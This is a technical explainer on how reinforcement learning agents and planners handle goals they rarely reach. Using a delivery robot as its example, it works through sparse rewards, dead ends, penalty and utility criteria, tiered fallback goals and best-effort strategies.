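# Fallback objectives for agents that rarely achieve their primary goal

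## Why some goals are rarely achieved, and what a second objective is for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score instead of worked examples. Planning is a related field in which the program already has a description of how its surroundings behave and computes what to do before acting. In both, a designer gives the program a goal. If the program rarely or never reaches it, designers often add a second objective, which can be something to do instead, a reward for partial progress, or a side task to practise on. Which of these helps depends on why the program rarely reaches the goal.

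One example is a delivery robot that has to carry a parcel from its base to a distant room in a large building on each run, but seldom gets there.

### The basic terms

The agent is the robot's control program. At each step, the agent is in some state (the robot's position, its battery charge, whether the door ahead is open) and picks an action, such as turning left. It then enters a new state and receives a reward, which is a single number. If the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there, the problem is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in both fields. The agent picks actions using a rule called a policy, which is a table in small problems and usually a neural network in large ones. An episode is one run from start to finish.

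A reinforcement learning agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time, not the next reward alone. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives the discounted return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that rewards more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps away count for little, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, that is roughly 100 steps. A reward of 1 for a delivery 200 steps away is then worth about 0.13 at the start.

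The value of a state is the agent's expected return from there if it follows its policy. A Q-value is the expected return after taking a particular action in a state and following the policy from then on. If the agent has correct Q-values for the best policy, it can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Many learning algorithms estimate these values from experience, by moving each estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state.

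The goal probability is the chance that a given policy ever reaches the goal.

### Sparse reward and the corridor

The simplest reward for the delivery robot is 1 when the parcel is in the room and 0 otherwise. This is called a sparse reward because it is non-zero only on rare events such as success. *Learning by Playing* (Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) defines it for robot arms as 1 when the state is within a small distance of the goal state and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is easy to specify. For example, a force sensor in a box is enough to detect that the arm has put a block inside.

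Agents usually explore by mixing in random actions without regard to what they have already tried. According to the survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), this undirected exploration almost never works when the reward is sparse, because the agent has no local indication of how to improve.

Suppose the robot's route has 20 junctions with two ways to turn at each, and after any wrong turn somebody carries the robot back to base and a new episode begins. A robot turning at random arrives with probability (1/2)^20, or on average once in 1,048,576 episodes. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks*, showed that in a chain of N states where any wrong action ends the episode, the expected number of failures before the first success is 2^(N−1) − 1. Each extra junction therefore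 doubles the expected number of episodes needed. Even after 1,048,576 episodes, there is a 37% chance that the robot has never arrived.

The agent learns nothing before its first success. If all Q-values start at zero and every failed episode gives zero reward, each update leaves them at zero. Right and wrong turns keep the same Q-value, so the millionth episode is as random as the first. Even the first success changes little. A learner that updates one step at a time, and keeps no record of old episodes, credits only the last turn. It then has to get through 19 junctions by chance to credit the turn before that, then 18, and so on, which takes about another million episodes in total.

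The difficulty comes from episodes giving the same return, and it matters little whether that return is zero. Moerland and colleagues ran a random policy for 50,000 episodes in each of several standard test environments, and in the hard ones nearly every episode gave the same return. In Mountain Car, where a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley, that return is −200, one point lost for each of 200 steps. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, it is zero. Random play there earns a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018).

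The corridor, though, is a worst case for a particular kind of learner. Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that learning time no longer grows exponentially if the designer penalizes the agent for each action or changes the starting values. Suppose every Q-value in the corridor starts at 1 instead of 0, and the agent replaces an estimate outright after each try. A wrong turn drops that turn's estimate to zero, so the agent never repeats it, and at most 20 episodes fail. However, this method needs a separate table entry for every junction, and a robot that steers by camera images hardly ever meets the same state twice.

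Moerland and colleagues found that a neural network solves the corridor quite easily when the correct action is the same at every step, because networks readily generalise a rule like "always go right". The problem became hard only when they varied the correct action along the chain. Many practical tasks are also easier than the corridor. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) showed that many test environments can be solved by a crude method: estimate how each action turns out if all later actions are random, then refine that estimate with at most a few steps of lookahead. The bound on the training it needs is exponential only in the amount of lookahead, which is typically much smaller than the length of the task.

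Researchers still use corridors as stress tests. *ReversedQ* (2026) uses a two-branch corridor, known as a combination lock, in which an agent cannot recover from any error. One branch ends in a reward of 0.25 and the other in a reward of 1.0, so an agent can settle for the poorer branch before it has reached the end of the better one.

### Hard to discover, or unlikely at best

An agent may rarely succeed because it has not found a policy that reaches the goal nearly every time, even though one exists. In the corridor, the right sequence of turns has a goal probability of 1, while random turning has a goal probability of one in a million. Success can also be rare under every policy. If the room is locked nine days in ten, no policy has a goal probability above 0.1, however long the agent trains. In the extreme case, the robot is in a dead end, a state from which no policy can reach the goal.

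Åström, Topp and Malec (2025) encountered both in *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*. In one of their environments, a car between two hills receives a reward of 500 for reaching the top of the steeper hill and 10 for the easier one. The steeper summit is reachable, but a conventional learner reached it in only two of eight runs. In Cliff Walking, a grid of 48 cells, ten cells are cliff and send the agent straight back to the start, so an agent told to reach every cell can reach at most 38. In Frozen Lake, the agent moves in the intended direction on the ice only one time in three, and even the best policy averages a reward of about 0.7.

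Because of that ceiling, one of the training methods wasted time on goals with nothing left to learn. The method picked practice goals that the agent reached at a moderate rate, on the assumption that these were half-learned. On the ice, the agent already had the best policy for some of them.

A goal that is hard to discover calls for better exploration, hints or practice. These don't help when the room is locked, so it is more useful to decide what the robot should do on the other nine days.

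An agent that has never succeeded has a record of all zeros, whether its goal is hard to reach or impossible. Suppose the designer initially thinks the room is equally likely to be at the end of the 20-turn corridor or sealed off. After 10,000 failed random episodes, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the room is reachable from 50% to 49.8%. Lowering it to 5% takes about 3.1 million failures.

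Better exploration shortens the search but does not remove the dilemma, as *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) proved. In its example, an action leads to a better state with unknown probability ε. If ε is above zero, however small, the best policy keeps trying that action and earns 1 per step in the long run. If ε is exactly zero, the best policy takes a different action and earns 1/2 per step. A learner's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy. No algorithm can limit its regret within a time polynomial in 1/ε for every positive ε and also keep its regret down to a power of the logarithm of time when ε is zero. A learner that quickly gives up on the better state will therefore, when ε is tiny but positive, keep losing reward for longer than any polynomial in 1/ε.

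Their algorithm, TUCRL, is a compromise. Once it has tried an action often enough, it treats any transition it has never seen from that action as impossible, then reconsiders at longer and longer intervals. They compared it with an older algorithm, UCRL, which is optimistic about anything it has not yet seen. In a simulated taxi task where 100 of the 500 listed states could never occur, UCRL kept trying to reach those states and lost reward at a steady rate, while TUCRL learned the task. The theorem applies to continuing tasks with no deadline. When the horizon is fixed and known, the agent can limit its exploration to states it can reach in time, although a record of zeros is no more informative there.

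Information other than reward can settle the matter, such as a floor plan, a reading from a sensor on the lock, or the robot's recording of a person walking the route once.

### Fallback, surrogate and auxiliary objectives

The robot's primary objective, the goal the designer wants achieved, is delivery to the room. Designers add three kinds of objective to the primary one, and the literature does not always distinguish between them.

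A fallback objective is a goal the agent should pursue when it cannot achieve the primary one, or when the primary one is not worth pursuing. For the robot, the fallback is to return to base with the parcel. This is worse than delivering the parcel but much better than ending up with a flat battery outside a locked door. The designer wants the fallback outcome for its own sake, and it does not help the robot find the room.

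A designer rewards a surrogate objective instead of the primary one, or in addition to it, because the surrogate is easier to achieve or measure. Here the robot might get a small reward for every metre it moves closer to the room. Getting closer isn't the designer's goal, but if the route leads steadily towards the room, the robot gets a signal at the first junction instead of after the twentieth, and can learn each turn separately. Adding rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning is called reward shaping. Riedmiller and colleagues point out that a reward shaped by the experimenter inevitably biases the solutions an agent can find. The robot will learn the wrong turn if the only open route first leads away from the room, and will learn to wait outside the door if the room is locked.

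An auxiliary objective is a goal trained alongside the primary one to supply experience or useful internal features, rather than for its own sake. In the system that Riedmiller and colleagues built, each auxiliary task has its own reward and its own policy, a scheduler decides which policy controls the arm next, and all the policies learn from the shared experience. The main task's reward does not change. The auxiliary tasks help by leaving the arm in useful positions. For example, a policy for moving an object ends with the gripper close to it, where a lifting policy is more likely to earn its own reward by chance. A delivery robot could similarly practise opening doors, which would help it get further by chance.

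The same behaviour can be a fallback, an auxiliary task or a surrogate, depending on why the designer rewards it. For a delivery robot, returning to base is a fallback if the designer wants the robot home after a failed delivery. It is an auxiliary task if the robot practises it only to learn the corridors. It is a surrogate if deliveries are hard to check and the designer instead rewards the robot for returning with an empty tray, a reward it could also earn by dropping the parcel along the way.

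A fallback is meant for a goal that is unlikely to be achieved even with the best behavior, while surrogates and auxiliary tasks are meant for a goal that is hard to discover. A designer cannot tell from the reward record which problem the robot has, and so can easily pick the wrong remedy.

### An agent with no second objective

When a learner has seen no reward, all its options tie, so its behavior depends on how the program breaks ties. In theory it picks at random, but a program that always takes the first action on its list repeats that action indefinitely, apart from any random exploration the designer has added.

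Neural networks tend to drift even when there is no reward to learn from. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The problem with DDPG*, studied a then widely used algorithm for continuous actions, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their Q-values. When they trained it on a one-dimensional toy problem with all reward removed, the actor very quickly moved to an extreme, always going hard left or hard right. This happened because the actor follows the slope of the critic's estimates, and a newly initialised network's output is close to zero but not perfectly flat.

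Training without reward can do lasting damage, even if the agent finds a reward later. In the version of the toy problem with a reward, a single tiny step to the left succeeds. All runs that found the reward within 50 steps learned the task, compared with 87% of those that had not found it after 1,600 steps. In the failed runs, the actor always went right. The critic's estimates had become flat around that action, so they gave the actor no direction for improvement, even though random moves kept producing rewards. Training the stuck networks on experience from the optimal policy did not fix them. These results are for one family of algorithms from 2019, but they rule out the assumption that an agent without reward stays unchanged until its first success.

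A planner has a different problem. It has a model of the building and can compute the probability that each action will lead to the goal. If the room is sealed, that probability is zero for every action, so the primary objective gives the planner no reason to drive back to base rather than stand still or roll down the stairs. But if the model gives one route a one-in-a-million chance of success, a planner that scores plans by goal probability alone will always take that route, regardless of the effect on the battery, the parcel or the robot.

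## When the goal may be out of reach for any plan

Planners usually rank plans by expected cost, not by goal probability. The standard model is the stochastic shortest path problem, a Markov decision process in which every action has a cost, such as a minute of driving, and costs stop once the agent reaches a goal state. Let J(s) be the lowest expected total cost of getting from state s to the goal. J is zero at the goal, and everywhere else it satisfies the Bellman equation:

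$$J(s) = \min_{a} \left[ C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, J(s') \right]$$

Here C(s,a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, and T(s,a,s′) is the probability that this leads to state s′. A planner can start from any guess at J, apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing, and then choose the action with the lowest total in each state.

The method assumes that at least one policy reaches the goal from every state with probability 1, and that any policy that may fail to reach it has an infinite expected cost. Without the second assumption, an agent could minimize its expected cost by going round a zero-cost loop forever.

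Dead ends break the assumption that some policy always succeeds. Suppose the delivery robot receives a penalty of 1 per minute until it delivers the parcel, and every route passes a staircase that it might fall down. A robot that falls never delivers the parcel, so its total penalty is infinite. Any chance of an infinite penalty, however small, makes the expected penalty infinite. A five-minute route with a 1% risk of falling therefore has the same expected penalty as a five-hour route with a 60% risk.

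Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, separated the case where no plan is certain to succeed from a milder one, where the robot's starting point is known and at least one route from there avoids the stairs entirely. In the milder case, expected cost still works as an objective. A search that begins with low cost estimates keeps raising its estimate for the bottom of the stairs, so it chooses the safe route.

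Discounting makes the sum finite again, but it also implicitly sets a cost for failure. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 per step forever adds up to 100, so the planner treats failure as costing 100, whether or not the designer intended that figure. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, proved that for any discount factor there is a problem in which the planner prefers the plan with the lower probability of reaching the goal.

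Minimising expected cost can favour a policy that rarely reaches the goal, even when expected cost is finite without discounting. In an example from *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012), staying in the dead end has zero cost. Two policies each reach the goal with probability 0.95, at expected costs of 1.1 and 2.1. A third reaches it with probability 0.05, but its first action has a cost of −1, which lowers its expected cost to −0.9. A planner that minimises expected cost therefore chooses the third policy.

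### Maximising goal probability alone

One response is to ignore costs and choose the policy with the highest goal probability. If P*(s) is the highest goal probability that any policy achieves from state s, then P* is 1 at the goal, and elsewhere:

$$P^*(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, P^*(s')$$

Dead ends are the states where P* is zero, so solving this equation also finds them. This is useful because a planner rarely has a list of dead ends in advance. A robot in a sealed wing, for example, may still be able to drive around, and its position alone doesn't show that it can't reach the goal.

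The equation can have several solutions. Suppose the robot can wait in a corridor. Waiting leads back to the same state, so the equation holds there for any value at or above the true one, including a false value of 1. Even with the correct values, waiting ties with driving on because it leaves the best achievable probability unchanged, so a planner that breaks ties carelessly could wait forever. Kolobov and colleagues handle the false solutions with an extra step that finds and removes such loops.

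Costs would break the tie, but this criterion ignores them, so it also doesn't distinguish between a five-minute plan and a five-hour plan with the same chance of success.

### A price on failure

Another response is to assign failure a finite penalty. Kolobov and colleagues use the example of someone who has an expensive concert ticket and remembers on the day that the concert is in another city. A private jet would almost certainly get there in time. A regular flight with a connection is far cheaper but might arrive too late. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the regular flight is the sensible choice.

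The obvious way to write this down is to charge the agent a penalty D when it enters a dead end, and then stop. This leads to a paradox. Take a state with a single action, which reaches the goal with probability ε, leads to a dead end otherwise, and costs ε(D + 1). The expected cost is:

$$\varepsilon(D+1) + (1-\varepsilon)D = D + \varepsilon$$

With D = 100 and ε = 0.01, the action costs 1.01 and the expected penalty is 99, for a total of 100.01. The dead end itself costs 100, so a planner would put the agent there rather than in a state where it still has a chance of reaching the goal.

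Kolobov and colleagues point out that raising D doesn't help, since the total always exceeds D by ε. That is true of their example because the action's cost rises with D. If the action has a fixed cost c, the state looks worse than a dead end only when c is greater than εD, so a large enough D prevents this, but no single value of D does so for every problem.

The paradox arises because an agent in the dead end may stop, while an agent with a slim chance has to pay for the attempt. The repair is to let the agent stop anywhere. Whenever the expected cost of carrying on is D or more, it pays D and gives up:

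$$J(s) = \min\left\{ D,\ \min_{a} \left[ C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, J(s') \right] \right\}$$

The state in the paradox now costs D, the same as a dead end. The change is equivalent to adding a "give up" action that costs D and ends the process from any state. Every state then has a guaranteed way to finish, so the problem is again an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem, which the standard algorithms solve.

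The repair also changes the meaning of D from the damage done by a dead end to the highest expected cost the agent should accept to reach the goal.

### Two long shots

Suppose the robot has two plans for reaching a room that is nearly always locked, and it pays the cost of a plan whether or not the plan succeeds. Plan A succeeds with probability 0.010 and costs 10. Plan B succeeds with probability 0.011 and costs 1,000. With a penalty D for failure, the expected costs are:

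- giving up at once: D
- plan A: 10 + 0.990D
- plan B: 1,000 + 0.989D

Plan A beats giving up when 0.010D is more than 10, which means D is above 1,000. Plan B beats plan A when 0.001D is more than 990, which means D is above 990,000.

| Penalty D | Give up | Plan A | Plan B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 505 | 1,494.5 | Give up |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,910 | 10,890 | Plan A |
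| 500,000 | 500,000 | 495,010 | 495,500 | Plan A |
| 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,980,010 | 1,979,000 | Plan B |

The two thresholds are costs per success. Plan A costs 10 per attempt and succeeds once in 100 attempts, or 1,000 per success. Switching from A to B adds one success per 1,000 attempts and costs an extra 990 per attempt, so each additional success costs 990,000. Plan B's average cost per success is lower, at about 91,000, only because plan A would have achieved most of the same successes.

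A planner using the penalty does not consider goal probability directly. Kolobov and colleagues show this with an action that costs 1 and succeeds half the time, and another that costs 3 and always succeeds. With a penalty of D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so the planner is indifferent between them. At any lower D it prefers the riskier action, until D falls to 2 and giving up costs no more than trying.

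### Goal probability first, cost second

For some failures, any finite penalty seems wrong. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of a group planning to climb Mount Everest, where every route carries some risk of death. They propose that in such cases the planner first find the policies most likely to reach the goal, then pick the one with the lowest expected cost among them. Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed essentially the same criterion in the same year.

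The computation has two stages. The planner first solves for P* and discards every action that doesn't achieve it. It then minimises cost over the actions that remain, counting only runs that reach the goal. To do this, it replaces each transition probability with the probability of that transition given that the run eventually succeeds:

$$T'(s,a,s') = \frac{T(s,a,s')\,P^*(s')}{P^*(s)}$$

Transitions into dead ends get probability zero. What is left is a problem without dead ends, which standard algorithms can solve.

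A planner with this ranking always chooses plan B over plan A, whatever they cost. It would still choose B if B's goal probability were 0.010001. Freire and Delgado proved more generally that an arbitrarily small gain in goal probability can justify an arbitrarily large increase in cost. They illustrate this with a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. The further upstream the person walks before swimming across, the less likely the current is to carry them over the edge. The only certain way across is a bridge 10,000 metres away. A planner that puts goal probability first always sends the person to the bridge, even if a much shorter walk would make the swim almost as safe.

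Strict ranking also needs very accurate probabilities. To estimate the goal probabilities of A and B from trial runs, the robot's designer would need about 83,000 runs of each plan before a true difference of 0.001 was twice its standard error. With fewer runs, chance could easily decide which plan ranks higher, and the planner would then spend 100 times as much because of that result. This problem is worst for goals that agents rarely reach, because their probabilities are hard to measure and the differences between plans are small.

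A large enough penalty leads to the same goal probability as strict ranking, because any plan with a lower chance of success eventually scores worse as the penalty grows. The penalty needed varies by problem, and Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it, but they say it is usually easy to guess. In their tests on 21 problems from planning competitions, a penalty of D = 500 always gave a policy that was optimal under both criteria, and it took at most a tenth as long as strict ranking. Strict ranking was slow because its goal-probability stage checks for loops, which can involve every action in every reachable state.

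### Counting the cost of failed runs

Under the strict ranking above, cost means the average cost of successful runs. Teichteil-Königsbuch deliberately left out failed runs because their costs can grow without limit, and including them can favour policies that fail at low cost. Leaving them out ensures that the average is always finite.

The drawback is that failed runs also use time and battery charge. If an agent succeeds once in 100 attempts, the cost measure excludes 99 of them.

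Suppose the robot can choose between two plans, each of which reaches the goal with probability 0.5. Under the lift plan, the lift works half the time. When it does, the trip takes 1 minute and succeeds 90% of the time. When it doesn't, the robot spends 100 minutes on a series of ramps and succeeds 10% of the time. Under the corridor plan, the trip always takes 20 minutes. A robot that fails gets stuck only at the end of its route.

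Successful runs of the lift plan take 10.9 minutes on average, because the lift worked in most of them. The average over all runs of the lift plan is 50.5 minutes. The corridor plan averages 20 minutes by both measures. A planner that counts only successful runs picks the lift plan, although the robot would take more than twice as long on average.

*Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) proposed a criterion that avoids this, called minimum cost given maximum probability. It still puts goal probability first, but it also counts the cost of failed runs up to the moment when success becomes impossible. Stopping the count there keeps the total finite. With this criterion, the planner chooses the corridor plan. It still chooses plan B over plan A, because it compares costs only when goal probabilities tie.

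The lift example also shows that even a large penalty can give a different answer from strict ranking. Kolobov and colleagues state as a theorem that, above some threshold penalty, the two criteria have the same optimal policies. Their proof sketch deals with goal probability, but the criteria can disagree on cost. Once D is large, the lift plan costs 50.5 + 0.5D and the corridor plan costs 20 + 0.5D, so a planner using the penalty picks the corridor however large D is, while their strict ranking picks the lift. Freire and Delgado later proved a narrower theorem, which covers goal probability in general but covers cost only between plans that are certain to succeed.

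### Trading probability against cost

Freire and Delgado wanted a criterion under which reaching the goal always matters more than saving money on a given run, but a tiny gain in probability does not justify any expense. Their answer, GUBS (short for Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), uses expected utility theory, in which an agent assigns a number to each possible outcome and chooses the option with the highest average. A run with total cost C has the utility:

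$$U = u(C) + K \cdot [\text{goal reached}]$$

The bracket is 1 if the run reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The function u falls as cost rises but stays between a minimum and a maximum, and K is the utility of the goal itself. If K is greater than the difference between the maximum and minimum of u, every successful run ranks above every failed run, regardless of cost. Among successful runs, the one with lower cost ranks higher.

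This priority applies only to outcomes. A plan has some probability of leading to each outcome, and averaging over them allows a lower cost to make up for a lower chance of success.

For the two long shots, we can use u(C) = e^(−C/1000), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the cost rises from zero. Giving up at once has a utility of 1, plan A has 0.990 + 0.010K, and plan B has 0.368 + 0.011K. K must be above 1 for every success to rank above every failure. Plan A is best for K between 1 and about 622, and plan B is best above that. A planner with K = 100 therefore ranks every success above every failure but still chooses plan A, because plan B costs 990 more and raises the probability of reaching the goal by 0.001.

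The result depends heavily on how the designer counts failed runs. In many planning models, a failed run never ends and its cost is infinite, so u is zero whenever the agent fails. Plan A's lower cost then matters only in the 1% of runs that succeed, and plan B is best for any K above about 5.9.

Infinite costs for failure also give the designer a guarantee. Freire and Delgado proved that, if u ranges over an interval of width 1, a plan with the lower goal probability P′ can beat one with the higher probability P only if:

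$$\frac{P'}{P} > \frac{K}{1+K}$$

In their example, one plan succeeds with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000 and another with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. Any K above 89 guarantees that the planner picks the more reliable plan, while a smaller K may let it pick the lower-cost one. For the two plans that are unlikely to succeed, K = 10 is enough to guarantee that it picks plan B. The guarantee does not hold when failed runs have finite costs, as the planner's choice of plan A at K = 100 shows.

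*GUBS criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2023) shows how a designer can set the bound in advance. For any fraction α below 1, a K of at least α/(1 − α) ensures that the planner never chooses a plan whose goal probability is less than α times that of an alternative. For α = 0.95, a K of 19 is enough. No fixed penalty D gives such a guarantee across all problems, and strict ranking allows only α = 1.

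One drawback of GUBS is that the best action depends on how much the agent has already spent. Under the penalty criterion, past costs add the same amount to every option and so don't affect the choice, but under GUBS they do, because u flattens out. Suppose K is 100, failed runs have finite costs, and the robot has already spent C before it chooses between plans A and B. The cost advantage of plan A shrinks in proportion to e^(−C/1000), while the value of plan B's extra 0.001 of probability stays the same. The robot should therefore choose plan A if C is below about 1,828 and plan B if it is above. Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, proved that for exponential utility functions in general, the best policy puts goal probability first once the accumulated cost passes a certain level. The agent thus becomes less willing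 to economise as its costs grow, whereas most people would want a robot that is unlikely to reach its goal to become more willing.

The planner must also track accumulated cost, which takes more memory. And GUBS sometimes does worse than other methods on plain averages. In a simulated version of the river with a strong current, Freire and Delgado found that for the same expected cost, GUBS gave a lower goal probability than a penalty or a discount factor. They attributed this to the risk attitude built into the utility function, and a flatter function narrowed the gap.

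### What each criterion assumes the goal is worth

A designer who can't say how much reaching the goal is worth can cap the probability of failure instead. In *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, Otsubo (2024) argues that policies with the highest possible goal probability may be too conservative, and minimises cost among all policies that keep the failure probability below a chosen level. The best policy may then choose randomly between plans. If the robot has to succeed with probability at least 0.0105, it should toss a coin to choose between plans A and B, at an expected cost of 505.

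A cap still implies a tradeoff between cost and success, although the designer never has to state it. Raising the required probability from 0.010 to 0.011, for example, means accepting 990,000 in added cost for each additional success. The cap also has to be achievable. If the room is locked nine days in ten and the designer demands success half the time, no policy qualifies, and the criterion doesn't determine what the robot should do.

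After setting a minimum goal probability, a planner can optimize something other than cost. In *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026) look for the policy that can withstand the most disturbances before its goal probability drops below the minimum. A disturbance could be a gust of wind that overrides a drone's chosen move.

| Criterion | Assumed worth of the goal | Choice between A, B and giving up |
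|---|---|---|
| Goal probability alone | Unlimited, and costs never matter | B |
| Goal probability first, then cost | Unlimited, but costs break ties | B |
| Finite penalty | D, in units of cost | Give up below 1,000, A up to 990,000, B above |
| GUBS | K, in units of utility; a success outweighs any saving on a single run | A for K from 1 to 622, B above (with the utility function used here) |
| Cap on failure | Never stated, but implied by the cap | The cheapest plan or mixture that meets the cap |

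It is hard to defend treating the delivery of a parcel as infinitely valuable. Unlimited worth is easier to defend on Everest, but for coming back alive rather than for reaching the summit. A climber who turns round below the summit has failed by the planner's definition, but has avoided death, the outcome that justified the infinite penalty.

These criteria distinguish failures only by their cost. The penalty D is the same whether a robot gives up at base or ends up at the bottom of the stairs. Strict ranking also gives a robot outside a sealed room no reason to drive home, so a designer who wants it back at base must make returning a separate goal, ranked below delivery.

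## Plans with a ladder of goals

If a designer adds returning to base as a second goal, the robot needs a rule for when to switch to it. Switching too early means abandoning parcels the robot could have delivered, while waiting too long may leave it without enough charge to get back. Several planners accept a list of goals ordered by ambition and a rule for switching between them.

Most of these planners work without probabilities. The designer lists the possible outcomes of each action, and the planner searches for a plan that reaches the goal whichever outcomes occur. This suits a designer who knows what can go wrong but not how often.

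### Stepping down when an assumption fails

An ordinary planner has one model of the world and one goal. If something happens that the model rules out, the planner usually plans again from the new state with the same model, even though that model has just proved wrong. In *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior (Extended Version)*, Ciolek, D'Ippolito and colleagues (2020) proposed that the designer instead write several models, from optimistic to pessimistic, and pair each with its own goal to form a tier. Each more pessimistic model keeps all the outcomes of the one above it and adds others.

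Their example is a robot in a corridor of three cells, with its base at one end and its destination at the other. It can walk one cell at a time or run the whole length at once. The designer doesn't know the exact shape of the corridor or how sturdy the robot is, and so writes three tiers:

| Tier | Walking | Running | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Always advances, without damage | Always arrives, without damage | Reach the far end unscratched |
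| Middle | Always advances, but may scratch the robot | Always arrives, but may scratch the robot | Reach the far end, scratched or not |
| Bottom | May also scratch the robot without moving it | May also break the robot for good | Be at base, unbroken, for servicing |

The robot starts in the top tier. When a step has an outcome that the current tier's model doesn't allow, the robot moves to the highest tier whose model does. If it advances but picks up a scratch, it moves to the middle tier and stops trying to arrive unscratched. If a step leaves it scratched in the same cell, only the bottom tier's model allows that outcome, so the robot heads back to base.

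The planner chooses to walk, even though running is the better plan under the top model, where it takes one action instead of two and cannot fail. Ciolek and colleagues accept a plan only if each tier's policy reaches that tier's goal from every triggering state, meaning every state in which the robot might enter the tier. If the robot runs, one of the bottom tier's triggering states is a broken robot in the corridor, which can never get back to base. Walking at worst leaves the robot scratched where it stands, and it can still walk back from there, retrying any step that fails.

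The bottom goal therefore changes the robot's behaviour from its first action, even in runs where nothing goes wrong. If a designer planned only for the top goal and left the fallback until something failed, the robot would run, but it would have no fallback left when it broke. A fallback is useful only if the agent, while still pursuing the primary objective, avoids actions that would make the fallback unreachable. The delivery robot, for example, has to keep enough charge for the drive home from the moment it sets out.

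This protection can exclude useful plans. The models contain no probabilities, so the planner rules out running whether the robot would break once in ten runs or once in a million. If the robot could cross some stretch of the corridor only by running, no plan would meet the definition, and the planner would return nothing.

The rule for stepping down can also fail when a goal is impossible, because only a surprise triggers it and an impossible goal may not cause one. Suppose the robot already has a scratch when it starts. It can no longer arrive unscratched, but as long as every step moves it forward, everything that happens fits the top model, because a new scratch makes no difference to a scratched robot. The robot would stay in the top tier forever, pursuing a goal it can't reach. Ciolek and colleagues found that the planning problem then has no solution unless the designer removes "unscratched"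 from the top goal.

They compute a plan by translating all the tiers into a single planning problem. The translation has to rule out plans that rely on bad outcomes, since otherwise the planner might repeat an action until the action failed, just to qualify for an easier goal. They knew of only one planner that could solve such a problem, and it took about 600 seconds to produce a 29-state controller for the three-cell corridor. They offered this result as evidence that the method works, not that it is fast.

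### Best effort towards one goal

If a planner returns nothing when it can't guarantee the goal, it is of little use for goals that agents rarely reach. *Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) shows how to compute a sensible plan in such cases, again without probabilities.

They treat everything outside the agent's control, including other people, as an environment that reacts to the agent's actions. A strategy is a policy that can take into account everything that has happened so far. Let W(σ) be the set of environment behaviours against which strategy σ reaches the goal. Strategy σ₁ dominates strategy σ₂ if it succeeds wherever σ₂ does:

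$$W(\sigma_2) \subseteq W(\sigma_1)$$

The dominance is strict if σ₁ also succeeds against at least one behaviour that defeats σ₂. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy strictly dominates it.

Suppose the delivery robot finds the door shut, and somebody inside might open it. Knocking strictly dominates driving away, because knocking delivers the parcel if the person answers and driving away never does.

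Comparing every pair of strategies would be hopeless in practice, so the method uses an equivalent test that looks at one moment at a time. A history is the sequence of actions and events so far, and it has one of three values:

- **win**: the agent has a strategy that reaches the goal from here whatever the environment does
- **pend**: the agent has no such strategy, but it has one that reaches the goal if the environment responds favourably
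- **lose**: no strategy can reach the goal from here, whatever the environment does

A strategy is best-effort exactly when, at every history it can encounter, it does as well as the value of that history allows. It never gives up a guaranteed success, and it keeps success possible unless the environment rules it out.

A best-effort strategy always exists because the agent has a suitable action for each of the three values. In a winning history, it follows a strategy that guarantees the goal, which keeps every later history winning. In a pending history, it takes the next step along a shortest path to the goal, assuming the environment cooperates. If the environment does something else, the agent checks the value of the new history and continues from there. In a losing history, it can take any permitted action, because no strategy does better. These instructions never conflict, so together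 they form a complete strategy. If some plan guarantees the goal, the best-effort strategies are exactly the plans that guarantee it.

Designers usually write goals for these planners in linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "until". *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) uses it to describe a robot building an arch out of blocks that a person can also move. No plan guarantees the arch, because the person can always take it apart, so a standard planner reports that the task is impossible. A robot following a best-effort strategy keeps building in case the person helps or doesn't interfere.

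In the worst case, the time needed to find a best-effort strategy grows doubly exponentially, roughly like 2^(2^n) for a goal whose description has length n. Aminof and colleagues proved that the problem is in the same complexity class as finding a guaranteed plan or establishing that none exists. The worst case is uncommon. In *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023), De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu compared three implementations, and the fastest outperformed leading tools that look only for guaranteed plans.

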